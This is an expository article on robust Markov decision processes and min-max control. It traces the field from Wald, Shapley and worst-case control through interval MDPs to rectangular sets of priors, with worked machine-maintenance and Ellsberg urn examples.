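# Min-max control and robust Markov decision processes, from the first worst-case models to distributionally robust dynamic programming

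## Markov decision processes and the trouble with estimated probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step a decision maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward, and the system then moves at random to a new state. Operations researchers developed the model in the late 1940s and 1950s, typically to manage inventories, and it is now used in economics, health care and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. To use it, a planner needs the probability of each possible move after each action. Planners usually estimate these probabilities from records, and the estimates are often wrong.

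A robust MDP addresses that problem by replacing the single table of probabilities with a set of tables that might be true. The planner judges each way of acting by its result under the worst table in the set. This approach belongs to min-max control, a family of methods for planning against the worst disturbance or model within stated limits.

### States, actions and values

Let s be a state and a an action, with finitely many of each. The reward r(s, a) is what the decision maker earns by taking action a in state s; a cost is a negative reward. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The transition kernel P is the full table of these probabilities, with one distribution for each state-action pair. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

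The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 10 due in two steps counts as 10γ² today. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, mentions an older interpretation in which 1 − γ is the probability at each step that the process ends and gives no further reward.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may draw on the whole history of past states and actions, and it may randomise. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

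Vπ(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

### The Bellman equation and why value iteration converges

The decision maker wants the policy with the highest value. Comparing all of them one by one is hopeless even in modest problems, since 64 states with two actions each already allow 2⁶⁴ stationary policies without any randomising. The way out is to split the future into the next step and everything after it. Let V(s) be the best value attainable from s. Then V satisfies the Bellman equation:

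V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], where the sum runs over next states s′.

V appears on both sides, so this equation must be solved for V. Value iteration starts from any guess x, puts it into the right-hand side to get a new guess Tx, and repeats from Tx. Here T denotes one such sweep.

The method converges because T shrinks distances. Take two guesses x and y, and let d be the largest gap between them at any state. For a fixed action, the bracket computed from x and the bracket computed from y contain the same reward and differ only in the expected value of the next state. That expectation is a weighted average with weights adding up to 1, so the two versions differ by at most d, and by at most γd after discounting. If every action's score shifts by at most γd, the best score cannot shift by more. Hence

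max over s of |Tx(s) − Ty(s)| ≤ γ · max over s of |x(s) − y(s)|.

Such an operation is a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point, V. Because T leaves V unchanged, each sweep multiplies the distance to V by γ or less, so after t sweeps the error is at most γᵗ times the error of the first guess.

The fixed point V is also the best value any policy can achieve. Grand-Clément's proof considers following an arbitrary policy for one period from state s and then receiving V at the next state. By the Bellman equation, the expected total is at most V(s). The same bound holds over more periods, and discounting makes the final V term negligible as the number of periods grows. No policy can achieve more than V(s), and a policy that takes a maximising action in every state attains it. An MDP with a known kernel therefore always has a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every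 starting state.

The iteration can stop once a sweep changes no state's value by more than ε(1 − γ). The values are then within ε of V, and the policy they imply falls short of the best by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 18ε for γ = 0.9.

### A machine that breaks down

Equipment maintenance was among the first uses of the theory. *A Markovian decision process* (Bellman, 1957) studies a recurrence that arose from an equipment replacement problem. A two-state problem of the same kind can be solved by hand.

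A machine is either Working or Broken. The discount factor γ is 0.9. When the machine is Working, the owner can *run* it, which earns 10 with an estimated 0.2 chance of a breakdown, or *maintain* it, which earns 6 with a 0.05 chance of a breakdown. A Broken machine costs 20 and works again in the next period.

Suppose the owner always takes the same action when the machine is Working, with reward r and breakdown chance q. Write W and B for the values of the two states. Then

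B = −20 + 0.9W

W = r + 0.9[(1 − q)W + qB].

Putting the first line into the second gives W = r − 18q + (0.9 − 0.09q)W, and so

W = (r − 18q) / (0.1 + 0.09q).

This is 6.4/0.118, or 54.2, for *run* and 5.1/0.1045, or 48.8, for *maintain*. On the nominal model, which takes the estimated kernel at face value, the owner should run the machine. The margin for any single decision is thin, though. Under the *run* policy, a Working machine is worth 25.4 more than a Broken one. Running brings in 4 more than maintaining today, but its additional 0.15 chance of a breakdown lowers the discounted expected value of tomorrow's state by 0.9 × 0.15 × 25.4, or 3.4.

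Value iteration reaches the same answer. Starting from zero for both states, the first sweep gives 10 for Working and −20 for Broken. On the second sweep, *maintain* has a higher value than *run*, 13.65 to 13.60. From the third sweep on, *run* has the higher value, and after 50 sweeps the state values are within 0.28 of the exact ones.

Now let the true breakdown chance for *run* differ from the estimate:

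| True breakdown chance of *run* | Value of always running | Value of always maintaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 75.2 | 48.8 |
| 0.16 | 62.2 | 48.8 |
| 0.20 (the estimate) | 54.2 | 48.8 |
| 0.24 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| 0.30 | 36.2 | 48.8 |
| 0.40 | 20.6 | 48.8 |

Near the estimate, each 0.01 increase in the breakdown probability lowers the value by about 1.9. The two policies break even at a probability of about 0.229. If the true probability is 0.4, the owner who expected 54.2 gets 20.6, less than half of what maintaining would have earned. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from a log of 100 periods of running gives a standard error of 0.04, which is larger than the gap of about 0.029 between the estimate and the break-even point.

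### What estimation error does to a plan

In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui gave this sensitivity as their reason for looking beyond the nominal model, and called estimation errors a limiting factor in applying MDPs to real problems. The best measurements of the effect come from a mail-order company that sold women's clothing. For *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) obtained the records of 1.72 million of its customers and sorted the customers into 64 states by how recently, how often and at what price they had bought. The action at each mailing date was whether to send a catalogue.

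The researchers first held the company's existing mailing policy fixed and examined how much its estimated value varied from one batch of data to another. With 0.66 million transactions per batch, the standard deviation was 6.4% of the value computed from all the data. With 16.26 million it was 2.9%, so about 25 times as much data cut the standard deviation by only a little more than half.

Three years later, the same four researchers returned to the records in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007), which separates two kinds of variation. Internal variance comes from chance in individual customers' behavior. It would remain even if the model were perfect, but it averages out over a large customer base. Parametric variance comes from errors in the estimated model, and adding customers to the mailing list does not reduce it. The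 researchers divided the data into 250 batches of about 657,000 observations and used a discount factor of 0.98 per mailing period. The largest transition-probability error in each batch averaged only 0.011, but 95% of the estimated values fell between $26.59 and $30.49, around a full-data figure of $28.54. They also estimated rewards from the same batches, so not all of that spread comes from errors in the transition probabilities.

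For a fixed policy these errors mostly cancel, and the average over the 250 batches was $28.65, close to the full-data figure. They no longer cancel when the planner uses the estimates to choose the policy. Mannor and colleagues explain why with a problem that has one state and two actions, both with a true average reward of zero. The planner estimates each average from a sample and picks the higher estimate. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is above zero on average, because the planner tends to pick an action whose reward it has overestimated.

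The same thing happens with the machine. If the true breakdown chance of *run* is 0.25, running is worth 44.9 and maintaining, whose risk the owner knows exactly, is the better choice. An owner with a log of 100 running periods will choose *run* only if the log shows 22 or fewer breakdowns, which happens slightly less than 30% of the time. Every owner who makes that mistake also believes that running is worth more than 48.8.

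To measure the effect on real data, Mannor and colleagues computed an optimal mailing policy from one part of the records and then valued it on the rest. When the first part held 1% of the data, about 1.6 million observations, its estimate of the policy's value exceeded the independent estimate by an average of 6.3% of the true optimum, which was $33.59. That overstatement is roughly $2.10 per customer, while the best policy improved on the company's old one by $5.05. With 20% of the data, the overstatement fell to 1.6%, and the chosen policy earned 0.9% less than the best.

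Evaluating a policy on fresh data removes the optimistic bias from the forecast but does not improve the policy. Mannor and colleagues offer no way to improve it and doubt that a general one exists, because the data lack the necessary information. Their figures suggest that the loss can be small for a company with millions of observations of 64 states, but few planners have that much data.

Nominal planning also uses data efficiently. A theorem in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) applies when a planner can sample the next state for any state and action at will. With S states and A actions, about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, times a logarithmic factor, are enough for the nominal plan to come within ε of the best policy. For samples drawn on a schedule fixed in advance, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The requirement grows quickly as γ approaches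 1 and later rewards count for more. The factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and a million at γ = 0.99. The case for robust planning is therefore strongest when the planner cannot collect more data, when the records cover some actions thinly, or when the system may have changed since the records were compiled.

### The max-min objective

A robust planner begins with an uncertainty set U, which contains every transition kernel that the planner holds possible. Grand-Clément's simplest example takes all kernels whose entries lie within some ε of the estimates, with a wider margin for transitions that the records show less often. Let R(π, P) be the expected discounted return of policy π when the kernel is P. The objective is

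max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ].

For each policy, the planner finds the kernel in U under which that policy earns least, then chooses the policy whose lowest earnings are highest. Nilim and El Ghaoui minimise costs, so in their notation the same problem is a min-max. The usual picture is a game in which the planner announces a policy and an imagined adversary then picks the worst kernel in U. If U contains only the estimated kernel, the adversary has no choice and the problem is the ordinary MDP.

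The planner is guaranteed an expected return of at least the max-min value as long as the true kernel lies in U. Suppose the machine's owner thinks the breakdown chance could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4 for *run* and is sure it is 0.05 for *maintain*. Always running then guarantees 20.6 and always maintaining guarantees 48.8, so the owner maintains. If the original estimate was right, the expected return is 5.4 lower than it would have been from running. If the upper limit for *run* were 0.22 instead of 0.4, running would guarantee 50.4 and the owner would run the machine.

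The max-min objective takes no account of how likely each kernel is. An owner who thought the true chance was either 0.2 or 0.4, and who had to commit to one action permanently, could weigh the two cases by their probabilities and would run the machine whenever 0.2 had a probability above 0.84. The max-min owner maintains it even if 0.4 has a probability of one in a thousand, as long as 0.4 is in U. Likelihood matters only in deciding which kernels to include in U. The max-min policy also guards only against errors in the model. For each kernel, R is still an average over good and bad luck, so the policy gives no special protection against an unlucky run of breakdowns.

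In the machine example, the worst kernel is easy to find because a higher breakdown chance is always worse. Larger problems are not this simple. Grand-Clément works through a five-state case in which the return contains products of transition probabilities from different states, so it is not a convex function of the kernel and standard convex optimisation cannot be relied on to find its minimum. Between 2002 and 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, gave conditions under which the planner can instead take the minimum one step at a time, inside what became the robust Bellman equation.

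## Minimax control and the first models with unknown transition probabilities, 1950 to 2002

### Wald's rule and Shapley's game

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the max-min objective before robust MDPs existed, in papers of 1939 and 1945 and in the 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. He developed it for choices where the probabilities of the possible states of the world are unknown. Wald's rule is to choose the decision whose worst payoff across those states is highest. In a robust MDP, the decisions are policies and the possible states of the world are transition kernels.

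The machine's owner had only two policies to choose from and could apply it by comparing their guarantees, but a larger problem needs a worst-case counterpart of the Bellman equation.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley found an equation of this kind for two opponents. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, considered two players who move among finitely many states. In state s the first player chooses a move a and the second, at the same moment, a move b. The second player then pays the first r(s, a, b), and play either stops or continues in a new state, with probabilities that depend on s, a and b. Shapley required a positive chance of stopping at every step. If that chance is always 1 − γ, it acts exactly like a discount factor, and one sweep of Shapley's operator is

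Tx(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) x(s′) ].

For each state, the bracket is a table of numbers with a row for each a and a column for each b, and val is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee in a single game on that table, with randomising allowed. Suppose each player shows a coin, and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Always showing heads guarantees the first player only −1, while tossing a fair coin guarantees an average of 0, which is the most possible, so val is 0.

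The operator T contracts for nearly the same reason as in an ordinary MDP. If two guesses differ by at most d at any state, their tables differ by at most γd in each entry. The val of a table also changes by no more than its entries do. Suppose the entries of two tables B and C differ by at most e. The strategy that guarantees the first player val C in table C guarantees at least val C − e in table B. So val B is at least val C − e, and swapping the tables gives the matching bound on val C. Hence T shrinks distances by the factor γ and has exactly one fixed point, which is the value of the game. Each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state, which is to play the best mixture for that state's table at the fixed point. When the chance of stopping varies with the moves, 1 minus the smallest such chance replaces γ.

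In *Stochastic games*, Solan and Vieille (2015) credit Shapley with the first general dynamic model of a game. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped the condition that play must end. It also treated the special case in which one player is a dummy, so only one decision maker remains and the game becomes an MDP.

Shapley's second player is a real opponent with a finite list of moves, and both players know the transition probabilities for each pair of moves. For the game to describe an unknown transition kernel, the second player must choose a probability distribution. Satia and Lave built such a model twenty years later. In the meantime, control engineers worked on a harsher opponent.

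### Disturbances confined to a set

A controlled system moves from state x to a next state f(x, u, w), where u is the control and w is a disturbance such as wind or measurement noise. The usual approach gives w a probability distribution, but in the 1960s some engineers began to assume only that w lies in a known set W. Witsenhausen (1966), in *Minimax Controls of Uncertain Systems*, was among the first. For linear systems observed at fixed sampling times, Witsenhausen defined the guaranteed performance of a control law as its highest cost over all permitted disturbances, and looked for the law that minimizes this cost.

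With rewards instead of costs, and a final reward g at time N, dynamic programming solves such problems by working backwards from V_N = g:

V_k(x) = max over u of min over w in W of [ r(x, u, w) + V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) ].

The recursion is valid because the controller sees the state and picks u, the opponent then sees both and picks w, and the choice of w does not limit the choice of later disturbances.

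Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, worked this out for a controller who must bring the state into a target set by time N whatever the disturbances. The final reward is 1 inside the target and 0 outside, so V_k(x) is 1 on the set T_k of states from which the controller can force success and 0 elsewhere. To compute T_k, they first shrank T_{k+1} to the points that remain inside it under every disturbance in W, then took all states from which some control leads to a point of the shrunken set. They proved that this procedure gives exactly the states from which the controller can guarantee reaching the target.

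For example, suppose a water level x changes by u + w each hour, and the target is any level from −3 to 3. If the control u can be up to 2 in either direction and the disturbance w up to 1, the shrunken target runs from −2 to 2, so every level from −4 to 4 is safe one hour before the end. Two hours before the end, the safe range is −5 to 5. If the disturbance can instead reach 2 and the control only 1, the safe range narrows to −2 to 2 one hour before the end and −1 to 1 two hours before, and no level is safe three hours before.

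The same method keeps a whole trajectory inside a "tube" of permitted states, an approach Bertsekas and Rhodes suggested for chemical plants and spacecraft re-entry. For linear systems whose given sets are polyhedra, regions with flat faces, the computed sets are polyhedra too. For other shapes the exact calculation is very difficult, so they approximated the sets with ellipsoids, which leads to linear control laws. *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1973) extended the method to a controller that sees only part of the state, and identified when the best controller splits into an estimator and an actuator. H-infinity control is the branch of this field for linear systems. In *Minimax Adaptive Control for State Matrix with Unknown Sign*, Rantzer solves one of its games with a Riccati equation, a quadratic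 equation in matrices.

Set-membership control has a valid step-by-step recursion, but it ignores probabilities. In the machine example, breakdown is possible under both actions, so the opponent can make the machine break in every period of work. Running is then worth (10 − 18)/0.19, or −42.1, and maintaining (6 − 18)/0.19, or −63.2. The owner would run the machine and save the cost of maintenance, because maintenance is useless against an opponent who can turn a 5% risk into a certainty. To value maintenance properly, a worst-case model has to limit the opponent to choosing the probability of a breakdown.

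### Satia and Lave's uncertain probabilities

Operations researchers had been studying that problem since at least 1963, when Silver reported on it for the US Office of Naval Research in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. The first max-min treatment is usually credited to Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. They took a discounted MDP with finitely many states and an unknown kernel that does not change over time, and confined the kernel to a polytope, a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. For the machine, the inequalities 0.1 ≤ q ≤ 0.4 on the breakdown chance of *run* define such a region.

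Their solution method adapts policy iteration, an alternative to value iteration for ordinary MDPs. Policy iteration starts from any policy and computes its exact value in every state. In each state, it then checks whether taking a different first action and following the old policy afterward would give a higher value, and switches to a better action if one exists. Each round gives a policy at least as good as the last, and because there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, the process ends with an optimal one.

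The max-min version has to evaluate each policy under its worst kernel. Finding that kernel is itself an MDP, in which the planner's actions are fixed and the adversary chooses next-state distributions to minimize the return. An expected value is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum over a polytope occurs at a corner, and the adversary needs to consider only finitely many distributions. In the improvement step, the planner scores each action by its reward plus the discounted worst-case expected value of the next state.

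On the machine, start with *run*. The worst breakdown chance is 0.4, which makes a Working machine worth 20.6 and a Broken one −1.5. With these values, maintaining for one period scores

6 + 0.9(0.95 × 20.6 − 0.05 × 1.5) = 23.5,

so the policy switches to *maintain*. Its value is 48.8 in the Working state and 23.9 in the Broken state. Running for one period now scores at worst

10 + 0.9(0.6 × 48.8 + 0.4 × 23.9) = 45.0.

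That is below 48.8, so the method stops with *maintain*.

Each new policy the method produces is at least as good as the old one. If taking the new action once and then following the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout, even under the new action's worst distribution, then using the new policy for two steps is at least as good as using it for one, and so on. Discounting makes the later steps negligible, so the result also holds when the new policy is used forever. The argument requires that the adversary's choice for one state-action pair not restrict its choices for the others. Otherwise the worst distributions found for each pair separately might not form a single permitted kernel.

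Satia and Lave called this a game-theoretic formulation, and it closely resembles Shapley's game. In both, one player chooses actions, an opponent influences the transitions, and the value of a state is the value of a one-step game. The main difference is that Shapley's players move simultaneously and may have to randomise, while the adversary in the max-min model responds to an action already taken, so the planner gains nothing by randomising.

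They also solved the opposite, max-max problem, in which the kernel is the most favourable one in the set. Both solutions helped with a third, Bayesian formulation, in which the planner has a probability distribution over kernels and maximizes the average return. If every kernel with positive probability lies in the set, the best average return lies between the max-min and max-max values. For the machine, it is between 48.8 and 75.2 for any beliefs the owner holds over the range from 0.1 to 0.4. Satia and Lave used such bounds in an implicit enumeration, a search that discards whole groups of policies once their upper bound falls below a return already known to be achievable.

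Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) found two practical shortcomings in this work and its successors. Satia and Lave did not explain how to construct the polytope from data, and solving the resulting problem took at least ten times as much computation as ordinary dynamic programming. Iyengar also found no discussion of how the adversary's choices at one step constrain those at another, although the policy iteration depends on this relationship.

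### Linear inequalities and intervals

White and Eldeib's *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994) came closer to a statistical interpretation. For each state and action, it allows any next-state distribution that satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities, which can express confidence limits computed from records or a verbal judgment such as "a minor fault is at least twice as likely as a major one". Because each list applies to a single state-action pair, the model has the independence that the recursion needs. White and Eldeib gave bounds on the values and several algorithms for the max-min strategy, including modified policy iteration, which replaces the exact evaluation of each policy with a limited number of sweeps.

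With general inequalities, the inner problem is a linear program that minimises a linear function of the next-state probabilities subject to the listed constraints. For a problem with 64 states and two actions, like the mail-order company's, and a discount factor of 0.98, the contraction bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the initial error only after 228 sweeps. Each sweep involves 128 linear programs with up to 64 unknowns, so 228 sweeps require about 29,000. Ordinary value iteration computes a weighted average in place of each linear program.

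The inner problem is easier when the inequalities are just one lower and one upper limit on each transition probability. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) developed this case, now usually called an interval MDP, in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. For each state and action, the lower limits must add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, so that at least one probability distribution satisfies them.

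The worst distribution then requires no linear program. Sort the next states from lowest to highest value and give each its lower limit. Distribute the remaining probability by raising the worst state to its upper limit, then the second worst, and so on until the total is 1. Suppose an action can lead to three states:

| Next state | Value | Limits | Estimate | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
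| C | 20 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 60 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A | 100 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The lower limits add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. C gets 0.3 of it and reaches its upper limit, B gets the remaining 0.1, and A stays at its minimum. The expected value is 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 = 56, compared with 72 under the estimate. Distributing the 0.4 to the highest values first gives the best distribution, with an expected value of 84.

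No permitted distribution gives a lower average. If a distribution left C below its upper limit while A or B had more than its minimum, moving a little probability from the better state to C would lower the average. The same reasoning applies to B and A. Once no such move remains, the distribution is the one the sorting method finds.

The worst distribution depends on the values as well as the limits. If a later sweep raised C's value to 70, B would become the worst state. B would get probability 0.5, C 0.2 and A 0.3, for an expected value of 74. The planner must therefore sort the states again in every sweep, but one sorted list is enough for all state-action pairs because they share the same next-state values.

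The shared order also means that, for a fixed policy, one kernel minimises the policy's value from all starting states at once. Sorting the states by their worst-case values and filling every row of the kernel in that order produces this kernel. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, cite this result as a theorem of Givan and colleagues. It gave Givan and colleagues a rigorous reason to replace the minimum over whole kernels with a minimum taken one state at a time.

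Givan and colleagues gave each state an interval of values, from the policy's return under the worst kernel to its return under the best. These intervals can overlap, so comparing policies requires a convention. The pessimistic convention ranks policies by the lower end and breaks ties by the upper end, and the optimistic convention does the reverse. For a Working machine with limits 0.1 and 0.4 on *run*, always running has the interval from 20.6 to 75.2 and always maintaining has the single value 48.8, so maintaining is better under the pessimistic convention and running is better under the optimistic one. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, the 2000 journal version, gives a form of value iteration for both conventions.

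Planners also used intervals to make large MDPs smaller by merging similar states into one. The merged states usually have slightly different transition probabilities, and an interval that covers them all gives bounds that are certain to hold, because the planner knows these probabilities rather than estimating them from data.

When the limits come from estimates, the interval model can be far too pessimistic, because it treats each probability separately. For example, 1,000 observed transitions from one state-action pair might be spread evenly over 100 next states, giving each an estimated probability of 0.01. Limits of 0.004 and 0.016 allow a little less than two standard errors on each side. The worst distribution raises the fifty worst states to 0.016 and lowers the fifty best to 0.004, so the worst fifty have a total probability of 0.8. Their estimated total is 0.5, with a standard error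 of 0.016, so 0.8 is about 19 standard errors from the estimate, although each individual probability is less than two standard errors from its own estimate. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, make the same criticism of polytope models in general, saying that they lead to excessively cautious policies.

Interval MDPs are nevertheless still used, particularly in formal verification, where engineers want proven bounds on the probability that a system behaves correctly. Wu and Koutsoukos extended the method to the probability of ever reaching a desired set of states. This problem has no discount factor, so the usual contraction argument fails, but they proved another way that the method converges in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal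 Methods Meet*, report that the verification programs PRISM and STORM now include robust dynamic programming. The procedure in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still finds a worst distribution for every state and action in each sweep, once for a lower estimate of the values and once for an upper estimate.

### Convex sets, hardness and general state spaces

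Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001), in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, examined how far the approach extends beyond polytopes. They proved that finding the best policy against the worst model is NP-hard in general, but found it tractable for convex uncertainty sets. They set up a stochastic game between the controller and an adversary, and showed that solving the game gives both the worst-case value and the optimal controller.

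Their result also covers systems that are only nearly Markovian, in which the next state depends on some history that the model leaves out. If the true next-state distribution always stays within the set, whatever the history, the worst-case value is a lower bound on what the policy will earn. Bagnell and colleagues suggested using such bounds for the error from rounding noisy, continuous sensor readings to a finite list of states.

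Convexity alone does not make the problem easy. Ou and Bi prove hardness by encoding a logic problem, with an argument similar to that of Bagnell and colleagues. Satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem, asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a formula satisfies every one of its clauses, such as "x or not-y or z". In an encoding of this type, a process picks a clause at random and goes through its terms in order. At the term x the process ends without reward with probability p(x), and at the term not-x with probability 1 − p(x). Otherwise it moves on to the next term, and the planner earns 1 if the process gets past the last term.

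The adversary chooses each p(x) between 0 and 1 and must use the same value in every clause that contains x. The adversary can force the planner's return to zero only if each clause contains a term at which the process is certain to end, which is possible exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The planner has no decisions to make, so even evaluating a single policy is hard. This is true even though the uncertainty set is convex, because every transition probability is a linear function of the numbers p(x).

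The problem is hard because the adversary must use the same p(x) in different clauses, and so in different states. If it could choose p(x) afresh in each clause, it could easily satisfy them all by making the first term of each one true. A tractable model therefore has to keep the adversary's choices in different states separate, a condition now called rectangularity. Iyengar objected that Bagnell and colleagues had not discussed this condition, and neither had Satia and Lave or White and Eldeib.

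The MDP models above all have finitely many states, whereas a temperature or a stock level can take any value in a range. *Minimax Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (González-Trejo, Hernández-Lerma and Hoyos-Reyes, 2002) gave conditions under which optimal minimax strategies exist in very general state spaces, even with unbounded costs, for finite horizons, discounted costs and long-run average costs. It applied these results to systems whose disturbances have an unknown distribution, combining the control engineers' recursion with an adversary who picks probabilities. The paper did not provide an efficient way to compute the worst distribution or a method for building the set of possible distributions from data.

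## Ambiguity in economics and the origin of rectangularity, 1989 to 2003

The name "rectangularity" comes from economists, who arrived at the idea by asking how a person should make choices and stick to a plan when some of the probabilities are unknown.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a red ball at random is 1/3, but the chance of drawing a blue one could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Economists call the first kind of uncertainty risk and the second ambiguity.

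In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem about betting on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or green", which has a known chance of 2/3, than on "red or green". No single probability distribution fits both choices. A person who prefers red to blue must consider red more likely, and adding green increases both chances by the same amount, so "red or green" should also be the better bet.

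### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that such a person has too little information to settle on one prior, meaning a probability distribution held before any news arrives. The person instead has a set C of priors and values a bet f at its worst expected utility over the set:

value of f = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

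For Ellsberg's urn, suppose the person thinks there are between 15 and 45 blue balls, so the chance b of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the worst-case value of a bet is 1/3 on red, 1/6 on blue, and 2/3 on "blue or green". A bet on "red or green" wins with probability 1 − b, so its worst-case value is 1/2. The person therefore prefers red to blue and "blue or green" to "red or green", which are the choices Ellsberg described.

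Wald had already used the same rule for statistical decisions. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, published in a journal in 1989, shows which preferences the rule describes. Most of its conditions are standard, such as the requirement that a bet is at least as good as another if it pays at least as much in every case. The two distinctive conditions concern mixtures, in which a coin toss decides which of two bets applies.

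Uncertainty aversion means that if a person is indifferent between two bets, they like a mixture of the two at least as much as either one. For example, if an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, a person may value a bet on either color less than a bet with a known 1/2 chance of winning. Tossing a fair coin to pick the color hedges between the two bets, because it gives a winning chance of exactly 1/2 whatever the urn contains.

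The other condition, certainty-independence, weakens the assumption in ordinary expected utility that mixing two bets with the same third bet never changes which one a person prefers. Preferences in Ellsberg's urn example violate this assumption. People prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but an even mixture of blue and green is worth 1/3 and an even mixture of red and green only 1/4, because green hedges blue. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept the assumption only for third bets that pay the same whatever happens, which cannot hedge anything.

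They proved that preferences meet their conditions exactly when the formula above represents them for some utility function u and some closed, convex set C (convex means that C contains every weighted average of its members). Unless the person is indifferent between all bets, the preferences determine C uniquely.

### A plan that the planner abandons

The formula applies to a single choice. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, added a second stage to Ellsberg's urn. After the draw, the person first learns only whether the ball is green, and learns its exact color later.

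At the start, "blue or green" is worth 2/3 and "red or green" 1/2, so the person plans to bet on "blue or green". If the news is "not green", the chance of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b) by Bayes' rule, which is 2/5 if there are 45 blue balls and 2/3 if there are 15. "Red or green" then wins only on red and is worth 2/5, while "blue or green" wins only on blue and is worth 1/3, so the person now prefers "red or green". If the news is "green", both bets have won, so the choice makes no difference.

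The person therefore makes a plan knowing that, whatever they learn, they will not prefer it to the alternative. This is an example of dynamic inconsistency. Someone who is free to switch will end up with the bet on red or green, which is worth 1/2 at the start. Forbidding the switch would preserve a value of 2/3, so the person should be willing to give up as much as 1/6 to rule out switching.

The reversal happens because an urn with only 15 blue balls makes "blue or green" a bad bet once the person learns the ball is not green, but the same urn has 45 green balls, which make that news less likely. The person weighs both effects before the news, but only the first one afterward.

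The same problem makes backward induction give the wrong value. "Blue or green" has a worst-case value of 1 after "green" and 1/3 after "not green". The lowest probability of "green" is 1/6, so backward induction gives 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9, but the correct worst-case value is 2/3.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider's solution was to change the set of priors. Any distribution over colors can be split into a one-step marginal, which gives the probabilities of the first news, and a conditional distribution for each possible piece of news. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by combining a marginal and conditionals from its members, even when these come from different members. With more than two stages, the same must hold at every point where news arrives.

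The original set for the urn fails this test. The urn with 45 blue balls gives a 5/6 chance of "not green", and the urn with 15 gives a two-to-one split between red and blue. Together they describe an urn with 50 red, 25 blue and 15 green balls, which is not in the set. Each combination can be labeled with two values of b, one for the chance of "not green" and one for the split. The original set contains only the pairs with equal values, which form the diagonal of a square. The smallest rectangular set that contains it is the whole square.

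Rectangularity makes the step-by-step calculation valid. The expected payoff is the sum, over the possible pieces of news, of each one's probability times the expected payoff after it. Probabilities are never negative, so whatever marginal the adversary picks, the total is lowest when each conditional expectation is lowest. If every combination is in the set, the adversary can have all these minima at once and then pick the worst marginal. For a stream of consumption c and discount factor γ, this gives

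V_t = u(c_t) + γ · min over m of E_m[V_{t+1}],

where m ranges over the one-step marginals. If some combinations are missing, the recursion can give a value that is too low, such as the 4/9 above.

| | "Red or green" | "Blue or green" |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, original set | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| After "not green", either set | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| At the start, enlarged set | 1/2 | 4/9 |

With the enlarged set, the person prefers "red or green" from the start and never switches, so the model no longer produces Ellsberg's second choice, which it was meant to explain. The enlarged set also lets the chance of red vary from 1/5 to 5/9, which corresponds to 18 to 50 red balls, although the person knows that there are 30. Epstein and Schneider accepted that dynamic consistency is problematic in this setting.

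Their main theorem applies to preferences that satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions after every possible history, along with some milder requirements. Such preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the set of priors is rectangular and the person applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately. Dynamic consistency here means that if two plans agree up to today and one is at least as good after every possible piece of news tomorrow, it is at least as good today. The term "rectangularity" came from Chen and Epstein (2002), in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time*.

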